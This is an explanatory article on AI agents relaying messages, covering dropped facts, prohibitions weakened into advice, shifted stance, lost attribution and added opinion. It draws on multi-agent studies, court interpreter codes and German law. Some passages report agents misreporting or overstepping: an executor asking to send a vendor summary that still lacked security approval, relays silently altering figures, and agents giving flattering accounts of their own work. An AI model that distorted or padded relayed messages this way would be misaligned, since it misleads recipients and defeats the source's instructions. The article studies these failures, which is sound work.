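# How faithfully AI agents relay messages: loss, added opinion and ways to keep messages intact

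## What a relay is and how AI agents pass messages on

A relay is an agent that receives a message from one party and passes it, or its own version of it, to another. The source is the party whose message it is, and the recipient is the party the source wants to reach. A hop is one pass of a message through one relay. Several hops in a row form a chain, where "upstream" means earlier and "downstream" means later.

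People have always relayed messages for one another, sometimes badly. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI alters the opinions in messages, gives the example of the Berlin Wall, which fell hours after a confused spokesperson announced by mistake that the borders were opening "immediately, without delay". AI agents now do a growing share of this work. These are programs built around a large language model (LLM) that can also use tools, keep notes and carry out tasks with many steps. How faithfully an agent relays a message depends on how much of the source's content, force, stance and attribution reaches the recipient, and on whether the agent adds anything of its own.

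### Three settings

Agents pass messages to other agents whenever a system splits a job among several of them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which a reviewer establishes a finding, a planner works it into a plan, and an executor acts on the resulting instructions. The message that carries unfinished work from one agent to the next is called a handoff. It lets the next agent continue without repeating the previous agent's work, but that agent often receives little else. In the paper's experiments, the executor receives the handoff, the goal of the task and a list of possible actions, but not the policy record that the reviewer read.

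In a common variant, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task among subagents, which each do a part and report back. The orchestrator relays messages in both directions, turning the user's request into assignments and later turning the subagents' reports into an answer for the user. If it leaves a condition out of an assignment, the subagent has no way to detect the omission.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) uses a minimal relay chain to measure what gets lost. The first relay receives a short brief containing twelve invented facts and must restate the whole handoff. Each later relay receives only the message written by the one before it. If $m_0$ is the source's message and $m_i$ is the message after hop $i$, then $m_i$ depends only on $m_{i-1}$ and the relay's own instructions. A relay therefore cannot restore a fact dropped upstream unless it guesses correctly or goes back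 to the source. Zeng argues that this matters in practice because cost pressure is moving small models into relay positions, and because the text of the message is the only part of the exchange that a designer can specify when agents from different vendors work together.

In the second setting, the recipient is a person. For example, a coding agent describes the changes it made to a program, or an assistant summarizes a morning's mail. The person could read the full record instead, but that would take up the time they delegated the job to save. Often the agent is also describing its own work, so it is both the source and the relay, and has something like a stake in how the report sounds.

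In the third setting, there are people at both ends. One person asks a chatbot to draft, shorten, soften or translate a message, and the other may ask a chatbot for the message's main point. The message can therefore pass through two relays without either person having written the words exchanged. Liu and colleagues model this as two steps, generation and extraction. A first model writes an argument for a position the sender holds, and a second model, without access to the first one's context, reads the argument and identifies the position.

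This third setting is already very large. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Writing, which includes drafting, editing, summarising and translating, was the largest category of work-related messages in June 2025, at 40%. Users were sending about 716 million work-related messages a day that month, so roughly 290 million a day were Writing. About two-thirds of all Writing messages, work-related or not, were requests to change text the user supplied.

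Not all of that is relaying. Someone who wants comments on a short story has no recipient in mind, but the classification groups such requests with edits to an email that a colleague will read. The figures also leave out business subscriptions and date from mid-2025. They do show that by then people routinely used chatbots to rework existing text.

### Why the message changes

An email server forwards a message by copying its bytes. Anyone can check the copy by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the bytes, to see whether even one character differs. A language model instead reads the message into its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, and then generates new text. Its input, called the prompt, usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the message itself, one after another and all in the same form.

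A language model writes a message one token at a time. Tokens are chunks of text, each very roughly three-quarters of an English word. Chatterji and colleagues explain that the model is a function from a string of tokens to a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until the message is complete. Even a word-for-word copy is made this way, through a long run of draws that all happen to match the original.

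A setting called sampling temperature governs how far the draws may stray from the likeliest token. If the model gives token $k$ the score $z_k$, the software draws it with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

so that a low temperature $T$ concentrates nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token and a higher one spreads it out. Zeng ran the relays at 0.7, which leaves room for variation, and the model that graded them at 0.

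A low temperature makes a relay's output repeatable whether or not it is faithful, so temperature is not the root cause of unfaithful relaying. Suppose a source wrote "$48,200" and the relay is instructed to be brief, so that "around $48,000" scores higher than the exact figure. At temperature 0, the relay will then round the figure practically every time.

One wording scores higher than another partly because of the prompt and partly because of the model's training. An instruction to summarise a page in three sentences requires the model to leave things out, and an instruction to make a message friendlier may lead it to change the meaning along with the tone. Training usually has two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then developers train it to give responses that count as good, for example by showing it example answers or by rewarding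 it according to another model's grades. People seldom ask an assistant to repeat a text unchanged, and a smooth paraphrase is usually a good answer, so it seems reasonable to expect a model trained this way to paraphrase when it relays a message. Only experiments can show which of its habits do real damage.

Relaying a message doesn't have to change it. Models can reproduce a passage word for word when instructed to, and Zeng found that a strong model told to pass on the complete handoff lost very little. But unless someone gives that instruction or builds software that attaches the original, the recipient gets new wording.

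A single agent can also, in effect, relay messages to itself. On a long job, the record of the conversation and tool results can outgrow the context window. In a step called compaction, the system then replaces the record with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from the summary. The agent keeps an instruction the user gave at the start only if the summary includes it.

### A worked example

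Take an invented case. Ines, a manager, has a message for Colin, who is handling the purchase of some software:

> Brightwell's quote is $48,200 for the year. I need your comparison of the three bids by noon on Thursday. Do not send the vendor summary until Dana in security approves it. I think Brightwell may be a bit weak on support, but I have only seen two cases. Karim in finance told me, "They were slow in March, but they fixed it."

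She asks an AI assistant to pass this on and keep it short. Colin receives the following:

> Ines needs the bid comparison by Thursday. Brightwell's quote is around $48,000, which is competitive. It would be good to have Dana in security look over the vendor summary. There are concerns about Brightwell's weak support, and finance says they have been slow.

This is plausible office prose, and Colin would have no reason to distrust it, but nearly every clause has changed from the original.

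| Ines wrote | Colin received | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| "$48,200 for the year" | "around $48,000" | Lost content: the exact figure and the period it covers |
| "by noon on Thursday" | "by Thursday" | Lost content: the hour |
| Nothing on whether the price is good | "which is competitive" | Added opinion: the relay's own |
| "Do not send the vendor summary until Dana in security approves it" | "It would be good to have Dana in security look over the vendor summary" | Weakened force: a prohibition has become advice |
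| "My sense is that Brightwell may be a bit weak on support, but I have only seen two cases" | "There are concerns about Brightwell's weak support" | Shifted stance: a tentative view has become a firm one. Lost attribution: the view no longer belongs to Ines |
| Karim: "They were slow in March, but they fixed it." | "finance says they have been slow" | Lost content: the repair. Lost attribution: a named person's words have become a department's paraphrased view |

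Some of these changes are more serious than others. Colin may already know the exact price, in which case the rounding does no harm. The missing hour is worse, because he could deliver the comparison at five o'clock on Thursday and think he was on time. The first half of Karim's remark is roughly intact, but its point is reversed, because he was saying that the vendor had fixed a problem. The word "competitive" is a different kind of fault, because Ines expressed no view on the price and Colin will naturally assume that she did.

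The prohibition is the most instructive case because a check for missing topics would find nothing wrong. The message still mentions Dana and the vendor summary, but Colin could now send the summary this afternoon and ask Dana about it tomorrow without disobeying anything he read. Sun and colleagues illustrate their study with a very similar case. A reviewer notes that a summary lacks security approval, the approval is described in the handoff as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

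The harm depends partly on the setting. A human Colin who has worked with Ines for years might find the soft phrasing odd and call her. If Colin were instead a subagent with access to email, and an orchestrator wrote the shortened version as its assignment, it would have no history with Ines and no rule in its prompt against sending.

### How often agents fail one another

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems. Six expert annotators examined recorded runs of seven such systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on more than 200 tasks. The researchers identified fourteen kinds of failure and grouped them into three categories. Specification issues are faults in how the system or the task was set up. Inter-agent misalignment is a failure of the agents to coordinate with one another, and is unrelated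 to whether an AI's goals match human ones. Task verification failures are faults in checking the result.

An early version of the paper puts 37% of failures in this middle category, which is presumably where the "over a third" in Zeng's introduction comes from. In the version of October 2025 the share is about 32%. Cemri and colleagues divide it among six kinds of failure:

- restarting a conversation and losing its progress
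- failing to ask for clarification
- drifting away from the task
- withholding information
- ignoring what another agent contributed
- acting against one's own stated reasoning

The breakdown only partly supports citing the whole category's share as a reason to worry about messages between agents, as later papers tend to do. The largest of the six kinds, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can occur without any failure in passing messages. Withholding information, the kind closest to a relay dropping content, makes up 0.85%. The systems in the sample ran on models from 2023 to 2025, so the shares may well be different today.

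A message can lose a condition at a handoff without causing a failure that an annotator would notice, either because the condition did not matter in that run or because a later agent checked for itself. Relays may therefore lose information more often than recorded failures suggest. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy of communication failures alone, examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer and acknowledges that it does not cover problems in successful runs. It also allows several labels for one failure because causes interact, which suggests some caution about any table that gives each cause a single percentage. Sun and colleagues show that an agent can end with an acceptable action even after receiving a badly damaged handoff. Finding such damage requires comparing the message that went into the relay with the message that came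 out.

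## What it means to relay a message faithfully

Almost any rewording differs from the original somewhere, so judging whether a message was relayed faithfully requires a standard for which differences matter, such as whether the recipient would act the same way on either version. If the original says "by noon on Thursday", relaying it as "no later than 12:00 on Thursday" wouldn't change what the recipient does. Relaying it as "by Thursday" keeps more of the original wording but could make the recipient late.

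### The parts of fidelity

It helps to treat completeness as a sixth part of faithfulness, alongside content, force, stance, attribution and freedom from additions, since a relay can get every fact it passes on right and still leave out half of the message's facts. Ines's message to Colin can go wrong in any one of these parts while the other five are preserved.

| Part | What the relay owes | A version that fails only here |
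|---|---|---|
| Content | Whatever it passes on matches what the source said | "Brightwell's quote is $42,800 for the year" |
| Completeness | Nothing of the source's is missing | The whole message without its first sentence |
| Force | An order stays an order, and advice stays advice | "Try to get Dana in security to approve the vendor summary before you send it" |
| Stance | The source's position keeps its direction and its strength | "I am sure Brightwell is weak on support, but I have only seen two cases" |
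| Attribution | The recipient can tell who said what | "I told Karim in finance, 'They were slow in March, but they fixed it'" |
| No additions | Everything comes from the source, or the relay marks it as its own | The whole message, unchanged, and then "The price is competitive" |

The parts overlap somewhat. How sure Ines is about Brightwell's support is one of the things she said, so a change of stance could also count as a change of content. Keeping the parts separate is useful because a checker that looks for the names, figures and topics of the original would catch the first two versions and pass the other four.

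Completeness and freedom from additions mirror each other, and one can write both as fractions. Let $A$ be the set of separate claims in the source's message and $B$ the set in the relayed one. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{freedom from additions} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

A relay that passes on one correct sentence and stops scores perfectly on the second fraction but poorly on the first. One that passes on everything but adds many guesses scores perfectly on the first and poorly on the second. Both fractions weigh every claim equally, so dropping the price counts as much as dropping the rule about Dana's approval, even though these are very different losses for Colin.

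### Carriers, interpreters, summarisers and representatives

A relay's job determines which of the six parts it is responsible for. The simplest job is carrying, where a courier with a sealed letter or an email server must deliver the exact words, including any misspellings.

Court interpreters have to change the words of a message while keeping everything else intact, so the rules they follow are a good starting point for relays of any kind. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Interpreters' Code of Conduct* (2017), an interpreter must give "the closest natural equivalent" of the message and may not alter, omit or add any meaning. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) rules out word-for-word renderings that distort the meaning, but requires the interpreter to render every statement, however obscene, rambling or incoherent. The aim is for a person with limited English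 to understand exactly as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence would, so an interpreter who clarified a lawyer's confusing question would be giving the witness more than the code allows.

Nevada Courts also require interpreters to be impartial. Interpreters must disclose any interest in the case, and their fee may never depend on its outcome. An agent that reports on its own work would have trouble meeting the impartiality requirement. Both Nevada Courts and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida require interpreters to correct their own errors when they discover them.

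Florida Courts' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) forbids court interpreters from "summarizing", as well as from altering, omitting or adding. An agent asked for a summary may leave things out, but it must otherwise relay the message faithfully. The facts it keeps must be right, a prohibition must still read as a prohibition, and an opinion must still be attributed to the person who holds it.

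A representative chooses its own words when it speaks for the source. If Ines tells her assistant to get a better price out of Brightwell, the assistant may open with an offer she never mentioned. It must be loyal to her interests and stay within the authority she gave it. The phrase "which is competitive" might be proper from a representative whose job was to assess the bids, but a summariser that used it would be adding to the message.

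People seldom tell an AI assistant which of these jobs they want done. "Translate this for Colin" is a request for an interpreter, "pass this on and keep it short" for a summariser, and "sort this out with Colin" for something like a representative. The same model does all three jobs in much the same style, and Colin sees only the result.

Direct quotation reproduces the speaker's words: Karim said, "They were slow in March, but they fixed it." Indirect quotation reports their meaning: Karim said that Brightwell had been slow in March but had since fixed the problem. An assistant that quotes indirectly may change pronouns, tenses and names. It has to change some of them, because "I need your comparison" would be misleading if the assistant wrote it in its own name.

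That freedom can mislead the recipient. Suppose Brightwell made the lowest of the three bids, and the assistant writes, "Ines thinks the cheapest bidder may be a bit weak on support." The sentence identifies the right company, but Colin can't tell whether Ines or the assistant called it the cheapest. He may conclude that she connects the low price with weak support.

### Messenger or representative: the legal line

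German law distinguishes between carrying a statement and making one. Schuster's *The principles of German civil law* explains that merely transmitting a statement is not agency, and that the person who transmits it is a messenger (*Bote*). The rule of thumb in case solutions from the University of Trier is that a representative decides whether and how to make the contract, while a messenger only delivers a ready-made declaration. On the prevailing view, according to the University of Siegen's *Die Stellvertretung*, whether a go-between is a representative or a messenger depends on how the recipient could reasonably understand the go-between's conduct, not on what the go-between privately intended.

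The classification decides whose mistake matters. Section 120 of the German Civil Code covers a declaration of intent, such as an offer, that is garbled by "the person or facilities used for its transmission" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). The garbled declaration is valid at first, but the sender can cancel it if they would not have made it had they known the facts and considered the matter sensibly. The same condition applies to the sender's own slips. The sender must act without undue delay after learning of the error, and must compensate a recipient who relied on the garbled version, unless the recipient knew or ought to have known of the error.

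A representative, by contrast, makes their own declaration. It binds the principal directly if it falls within the representative's authority (section 164), and the representative's knowledge and mistakes are normally the ones that count (section 166). If the representative had no authority, the contract binds the principal only if the principal ratifies it (section 177).

Whose messenger it is also matters, at least in Austria, because it determines who bears the risk of a mistake. According to a 1982 Austrian Supreme Court decision in the legal database Jusline, senders bear the risk that their messenger gets a declaration wrong, and recipients bear the risk for a messenger they authorised to receive it. By that reasoning, Ines would answer for the assistant that shortened her message, and Colin for an assistant that summarises his inbox.

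In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a machine had relayed a message wrongly. An employee entered a price of 2,650 euros for a notebook computer, faulty software changed it to 245 euros on the way to the seller's website, and a customer ordered one (Ackermann, 2013). The court let the seller cancel, citing section 120, because it saw no difference between the software's error and a typing error by the seller.

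In 2009 the court decided a case in which a go-between had filled in a missing detail. By the issuer's account, its trader forgot to enter a conversion ratio for some gold-linked securities, and a second company entered the ratio for silver, 1 instead of 0.1. The issuer's liability rose tenfold. This time the court refused to allow cancellation, because the second company's staff had entered the figure they meant to enter, and their mistaken reason for choosing it didn't justify cancelling. The two outcomes fit the difference between garbling a message and adding to it, although the court didn't put it that way.

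Ackermann argues that dividing the work of producing a declaration should leave a business neither better nor worse off, so the business that organised the work should bear any error that arises only because the work was divided. His example is a chain of people copying from one another. If courts applied this to AI relays, a company that relayed messages through five agents could not use errors introduced along the way as grounds for undoing its contracts. It is unclear whether courts would do so, because the 2005 case concerned a number that changed in transit, and a judge may hesitate to call a system that composes new sentences a messenger.

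### Insults and stray instructions

Suppose Ines had added that Brightwell's salesman is an idiot. A carrier would pass this on, and so would an interpreter. Nevada Courts give the example of a defendant who shouts obscenities at a witness. The interpreter must render them all, even though they don't help the defence. But the interpreter should not act out the speaker's emotions. When a witness weeps, a sad tone of voice is enough.

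A summariser can do something similar in writing. "Ines is angry with the salesman and insults him" keeps her stance and its strength without repeating the insult, but "Ines has some reservations about the salesman" does not. If Ines asks for a politer version and approves it, the polite version is her message. But if the assistant softens her message unasked, Colin doesn't know that she is angry, and Ines doesn't realise this.

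An instruction inside the message is harder to handle, since it may be meant for the relay. Ines's request for brevity was clearly for the assistant, and her request for a comparison of the bids was clearly for Colin. But suppose she had also written, "Delete the old bids when you're done." If she meant Colin and the assistant deletes them, Colin may lose files he is still working from. If she meant the assistant and it passes the line on instead, Colin may delete his own copies.

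Quoting everything can defeat the sender's purpose, for example if Colin reads the line "don't tell Colin about the two cases yet." If the text doesn't make clear who it is meant for, the relay has to ask the source. Nevada Courts let interpreters pause to seek direction or ask a speaker to rephrase, provided they make clear that they are speaking for themselves. If the relay can't reach the source, it should at least avoid taking an irreversible step based on a guess.

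### Faithful and true

An agent can relay a message faithfully even if the message is false. If Ines misread the quote and Brightwell wants $42,800, an agent that passes on her figure of "$48,200" has still reported her correctly. Changing it to "$42,800" in her name would misreport what she said, even though the new figure is right.

Zeng tested what relays do with an error already in the message. Partway through chains of a small model (1.5 billion parameters), Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one and let the chain run for three more hops. The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the message format. The relays had little chance of correcting it, since nothing else in the message implied the correct name.

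A relay sometimes has better information than the sender, such as Brightwell's quote on file. There is a decent case for correcting the figure silently. Colin needs the right price and has little use for a record of Ines's mistake, and Ines would probably be grateful. Few people would call a secretary disloyal for fixing a typing error without comment. Dozens of notes a day about small discrepancies would also soon go unread.

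But the relay's correction may be wrong. The quote on file might be last year's, or Ines might have agreed a new price on the telephone that morning. If the relay corrects the figure silently, neither she nor Colin has any reason to check it, whereas someone who saw both figures would probably call to ask. The correction also hides what Ines believes. If she thinks the price is $48,200, she may have planned her budget around it, and Colin would want to know. This is presumably one reason why Nevada Courts have interpreters render even apparent misstatements. A witness's mistake can matter a great deal, and the interpreter shouldn't remove it.

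A marked comment gives Colin both prices: "Ines gives the price as $48,200. (Assistant's note: the quote on file has $42,800.)" He can tell which words are hers and settle the matter himself. Comments should be sparing, because repeated pointed remarks may colour how he reads her opinions, which is one way stance drift occurs. Still, a marked comment seems the better rule for anything that could affect a decision. Silent repair is defensible when the source would certainly accept it and it couldn't affect a decision, as with "Thrusday".

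If a relay judges a message too harmful to deliver, it can refuse and tell the source that it has refused. This doesn't make the relay unfaithful, because nobody receives a message that the source never sent.

### Whether a summary can be faithful

The definition runs into a problem when a recipient asks only for the gist. Every summary leaves something out, so if fidelity requires completeness, every summary is unfaithful, and a "more faithful" summary might just be a longer one. The Florida rule against summarising is consistent with this view.

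The natural way to judge whether a loss matters is by the decision the recipient faces. If Colin is deciding whether he may send the vendor summary today, he loses nothing when the relayed message leaves out the price, but a colleague setting next year's budget may need only the price.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a precise example of how truthful messages can leave out the information their reader needs. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the order and delivery are independent. The reader needs to know whether they match. Suppose each agent reports only its probability of a match. The first agent knows that the customer ordered type A, but the delivery is equally likely to be A or B, so it reports 50%. It would also report 50% if the customer had ordered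 type B, and the same reasoning applies to the second agent. The reader learns nothing from the two reports, even though both are truthful and perfectly calibrated. If the agents had instead reported the types, "A" and "B", the reader would know for certain that the delivery was wrong.

To measure the loss, let $Y$ be 1 if the types match and 0 if they don't. $U = (U_1, U_2)$ is the agents' private evidence, $S$ is what everyone knows, and $P^* = (P_1^*, P_2^*)$ are the exact probabilities that follow from each agent's evidence. Chu and Shen score predictions by logarithmic loss: a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what actually happened loses $-\log p$. Being certain and right costs nothing, and being confident and wrong costs a lot. The lowest average loss that anyone can achieve from some information $Z$, together with $S$, is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid S, Z)$, the uncertainty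 about $Y$ that is left once one knows both. The reporting loss is the difference between having the reports and having the evidence:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*).$$

The expression on the right is a conditional mutual information. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much seeing the raw evidence would reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the reports. The second equality holds because the reports are a function of the evidence. Anyone who has $S$ and $U$ can work out $P^*$, so $H(Y \mid S, U) = H(Y \mid S, U, P^*)$, and the difference is then a conditional mutual information by definition.

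For the connectors the sum is short. Given the reports, a match still has probability one half. Given the two types, nothing is uncertain:

$$H(Y \mid S, P^*) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2, \qquad H(Y \mid S, U) = 0.$$

So $\Delta_P = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or one bit, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The total uncertainty was one bit, so the reports lose all the relevant information. Their length doesn't cause the loss, since "type A" is about as short as "50%".

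Probability reports can also be sufficient, meaning that $\Delta_P = 0$. This happens when the agents' observations are independent of one another once the answer and the shared information are given. If $O_i$ are the odds that agent $i$ reports, $O_S$ the odds from the shared information alone, and $n$ the number of agents, the correct joint odds are

$$O = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{O_S^{\,n-1}}.$$

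Saying what evidence a report rests on can change the probability a reader calculates from it. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents all see the result of one inspection, which is right 75% of the time. It indicates a fault, which puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1. Each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, so the agents report odds of 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7. Multiplying these gives 63 to 1, but that counts the inspection three times. To count it once, the reader must divide by 3 twice, which gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A reader who didn't know that the reports shared an inspection might only multiply, and would put the probability at more than 98%.

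Chu and Shen checked that the loss occurs with real language models. In one task, one agent held an order's requirements and another held a product's specifications. Pooling their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications was right in all 60. If a rating meets a requirement whenever it is at least as high, only 18 of the task's 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would get between 42 and 46 of the 60 right, about as many as pooling did. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so for those two the loss came from the message format.

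In a second task, the researchers varied $\Delta_P$ across nine settings. For the larger of their two main models, the measured penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The smaller model deviated more, partly because its estimates of its own probabilities were inaccurate. The tasks were synthetic and the models fairly small, though the theoretical loss doesn't depend on the model.

Sufficiency is a limited defence of summaries because a summary is sufficient only for a particular question. The gist that serves Colin today may be useless next week if his question changes. The relay often doesn't know the question when it writes, a situation Chu and Shen study in a separate lookup experiment.

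Sufficiency also assumes that the reader knows how the reports were produced and draws every inference correctly. A relay that swapped "yes" and "no" in every message would be unfaithful, but its reporting loss would be zero because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. Sufficiency can therefore stand in for completeness, but not for the other five parts. A faithful summary lets the recipient decide as well as they would have with the original. It preserves the content, force, stance and attribution of whatever it passes on, and adds nothing. The recipient also has to know that it is a summary, or they will assume that the original contained no conditions beyond those in the summary.

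### What a later relay can restore

The same mathematics sets a ceiling for chains. Let $X$ be the source's message, $M$ the version that leaves the first relay, and $M'$ the version that leaves the second, which has seen only $M$. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

$$I(X; M') \le I(X; M).$$

The second version can't contain more information about the original than the first one did. The proof takes one line. The information that $M$ and $M'$ together carry about $X$ splits up in two ways,

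$$I(X; M) + I(X; M' \mid M) = I(X; M') + I(X; M \mid M'),$$

and the second term on the left is zero, because $M'$ depends on $X$ only through $M$. The last term can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

So even a very capable relay can get from "around $48,000" back to "$48,200" only by a lucky guess, which Colin would have no reason to trust. The theorem still allows a relay to put a muddled message in order, so that the recipient gets more out of the information in it. A relay can also use redundancy to repair errors. If someone upstream garbled the weekday in "Thursday 8 October", the relay can restore it from the date.

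The ceiling holds only while the relay has no other source. If it also has some knowledge $K$, the bound becomes $I(X; M') \le I(X; M, K)$, which can be higher. A language model always has some knowledge from its training, so it can often repair a misspelt city or a famous date. For private facts such as Brightwell's price, it needs access to a record. If the assistant checks Ines's sent mail, it finds out what she wrote and can restore it. Brightwell's quote gives the actual price, which may differ from what she wrote, so an assistant that uses that figure should mark it as its own addition.

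## What summarising relays drop and where repeated retelling ends

Psychologists studied relayed messages long before language models existed. In experiments published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave one person a text such as a folk tale, had them reproduce it from memory, and gave their version to the next person. This design, called a transmission chain, preserves every intermediate version, so researchers can see at which hop a detail disappeared. Bartlett's texts lost detail as they were passed along, and what remained came to fit what his participants already knew.

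In one of the first experiments with chains of language models, in 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that a model favoured much the same kinds of content as human participants do, including gender stereotypes and threats. This similarity may seem surprising, because people lose details partly by forgetting them, whereas a model has the whole message in its context window while it writes the next version and loses details only in the rewriting.

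### Attractors

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-hop chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The chains started from 20 texts written by people: news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, some of them abusive. Every relay in a chain had the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, or to continue it. After each hop, software scored the text's toxicity (roughly, how rude it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

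The researchers were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state that a repeated process moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever one lets go of it. To find one, they compared each text's score at the start, $x_0$, with its score after 50 hops, $x_{50}$, and fitted a straight line:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

The slope $s$ is the share of the original differences that remains at the end. If two texts start 10 points apart and $s = 0.2$, they should end 2 points apart. The attractor's position $\ell$ is the score that a chain would leave unchanged. Putting $\ell$ on both sides of the equation gives

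$$\ell = \frac{I}{1-s}.$$

The attractor's strength is $1-s$. At strength 0 a chain preserves every difference between texts, and at strength 1 all texts end at the same score. For example, if $I = 2$ and $s = 0.2$, the attractor lies at 2.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 10 would score 4 after one chain of 50 hops, 2.8 after a second and 2.56 after a third.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but that is a weak finding because the definition only requires differences between texts to shrink. The strength of the attractors is more informative, and it was greatest for toxicity, where scores fell very quickly to almost zero. Positivity hardly changed when the models had to rephrase, but it shifted noticeably under the two looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and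 Mixtral made them longer.

Attractors were stronger when instructions gave more freedom. Their strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase", on the scale from 0 to 1. Those two tasks differ in more than freedom, so Perez and colleagues also ran one task with five levels of permitted change, from "very minor" to "radical". Strength again rose with the amount of change permitted, except when the property measured was length.

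One example begins with a furious comment to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. The writer calls him a blow-hard and "no friend of mine". After 50 rounds of "continue" by GPT-3.5, the text had become a message of condolence to a dead friend. The rephrasing chain did much better, keeping the quarrel, the accusation of lying and the reference to Vietnam. But in its final version the writer says he needs "to end our friendship", although in the original he denied that they were friends.

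A single hop can give a misleading idea of where a chain will end. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama 3 model at the first hop, but after nine hops Llama's texts were much less toxic. But none of the four scores measures factual accuracy, and a message can keep its length and tone while everything it reports changes.

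### Repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how well facts survived repeated translation. Their relays translated short English texts from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news into another language and back for 100 rounds, or 200 hops. The main models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In one chain that went through Thai, the source sentence was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version at round 10, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The figure of 50,000 was still there, but it had changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so checking the final text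 only for the original number would not have revealed these errors.

Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore as a systematic measure. It splits a text into small claims and checks each one against a reference, in this case the original. The score reflects how much a text adds to the original but does not measure how much it leaves out.

The rate of loss depended heavily on the intermediate language. With Llama on the news texts, it was on average more than four times as high through Thai as through French. Mistral did worse than Llama in every language. The researchers suspect that more was lost through Thai because the models had seen much less of it than French in training, but Thai also differs more from English in script and grammar, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

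Translation chains through several languages lost nearly all of the original claims. With French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, the score was 0.054 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, so about one claim in 25 still matched the original. With only French and Thai, it was 0.063 after 10 rounds. The longer route scored slightly lower, but it has five translations per round instead of three, so its texts had been translated 20 more times by round 10. These results come from small models, which are often weak in languages such as Thai, and a larger model might do far better.

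### A news article after a hundred hops

Many relays, unlike translators, aren't expected to keep everything. Ines, for example, asked her assistant to keep her message short. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied relays of this kind in *Lost Before Translation*. They ran 100 chains of 100 hops from each starting text. Each agent was a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, run at a temperature of 1 with no memory of earlier hops. They told each agent that the information came from an AI agent, then gave this instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

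Their main text was an invented news article of 195 words. In it, the city of Riverside will spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries after a 6–3 council vote. The library director praises the plan, but councilman Robert Tran thinks the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to grow, citing a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. The article also gives survey results, dates, and the number of jobs the work should create. The researchers marked 26 items in the article and tracked which remained after each hop.

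On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked items (34%) remained after 100 hops. Chains lost about two-thirds of the items within the first 20 hops and hardly any after that. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, so the final versions contained more items per word than the article.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then had one more agent rewrite the last message for a human reader. This changed the average by only 0.1 items, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the added agent saw only that message.

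The items disappeared at different rates. In the table, the half-life of a kind of information is the number of hops after which half of it is gone.

| Kind of information | Examples from the article | Left after 100 hops | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | Over 100 |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million, 35 jobs | Over 50% | Over 100 |
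| Dates | September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People | Robert Tran | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 62% support, "a turning point" | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1 |

The relays generally kept what the story was about and dropped what a reader would need to judge it. This order may not generalise, because five of the twelve categories have only one member. For example, Riverside is the only place in the article and also its subject, so the experiment can't show whether relays preserve place names in general or only the name of the city a story is about.

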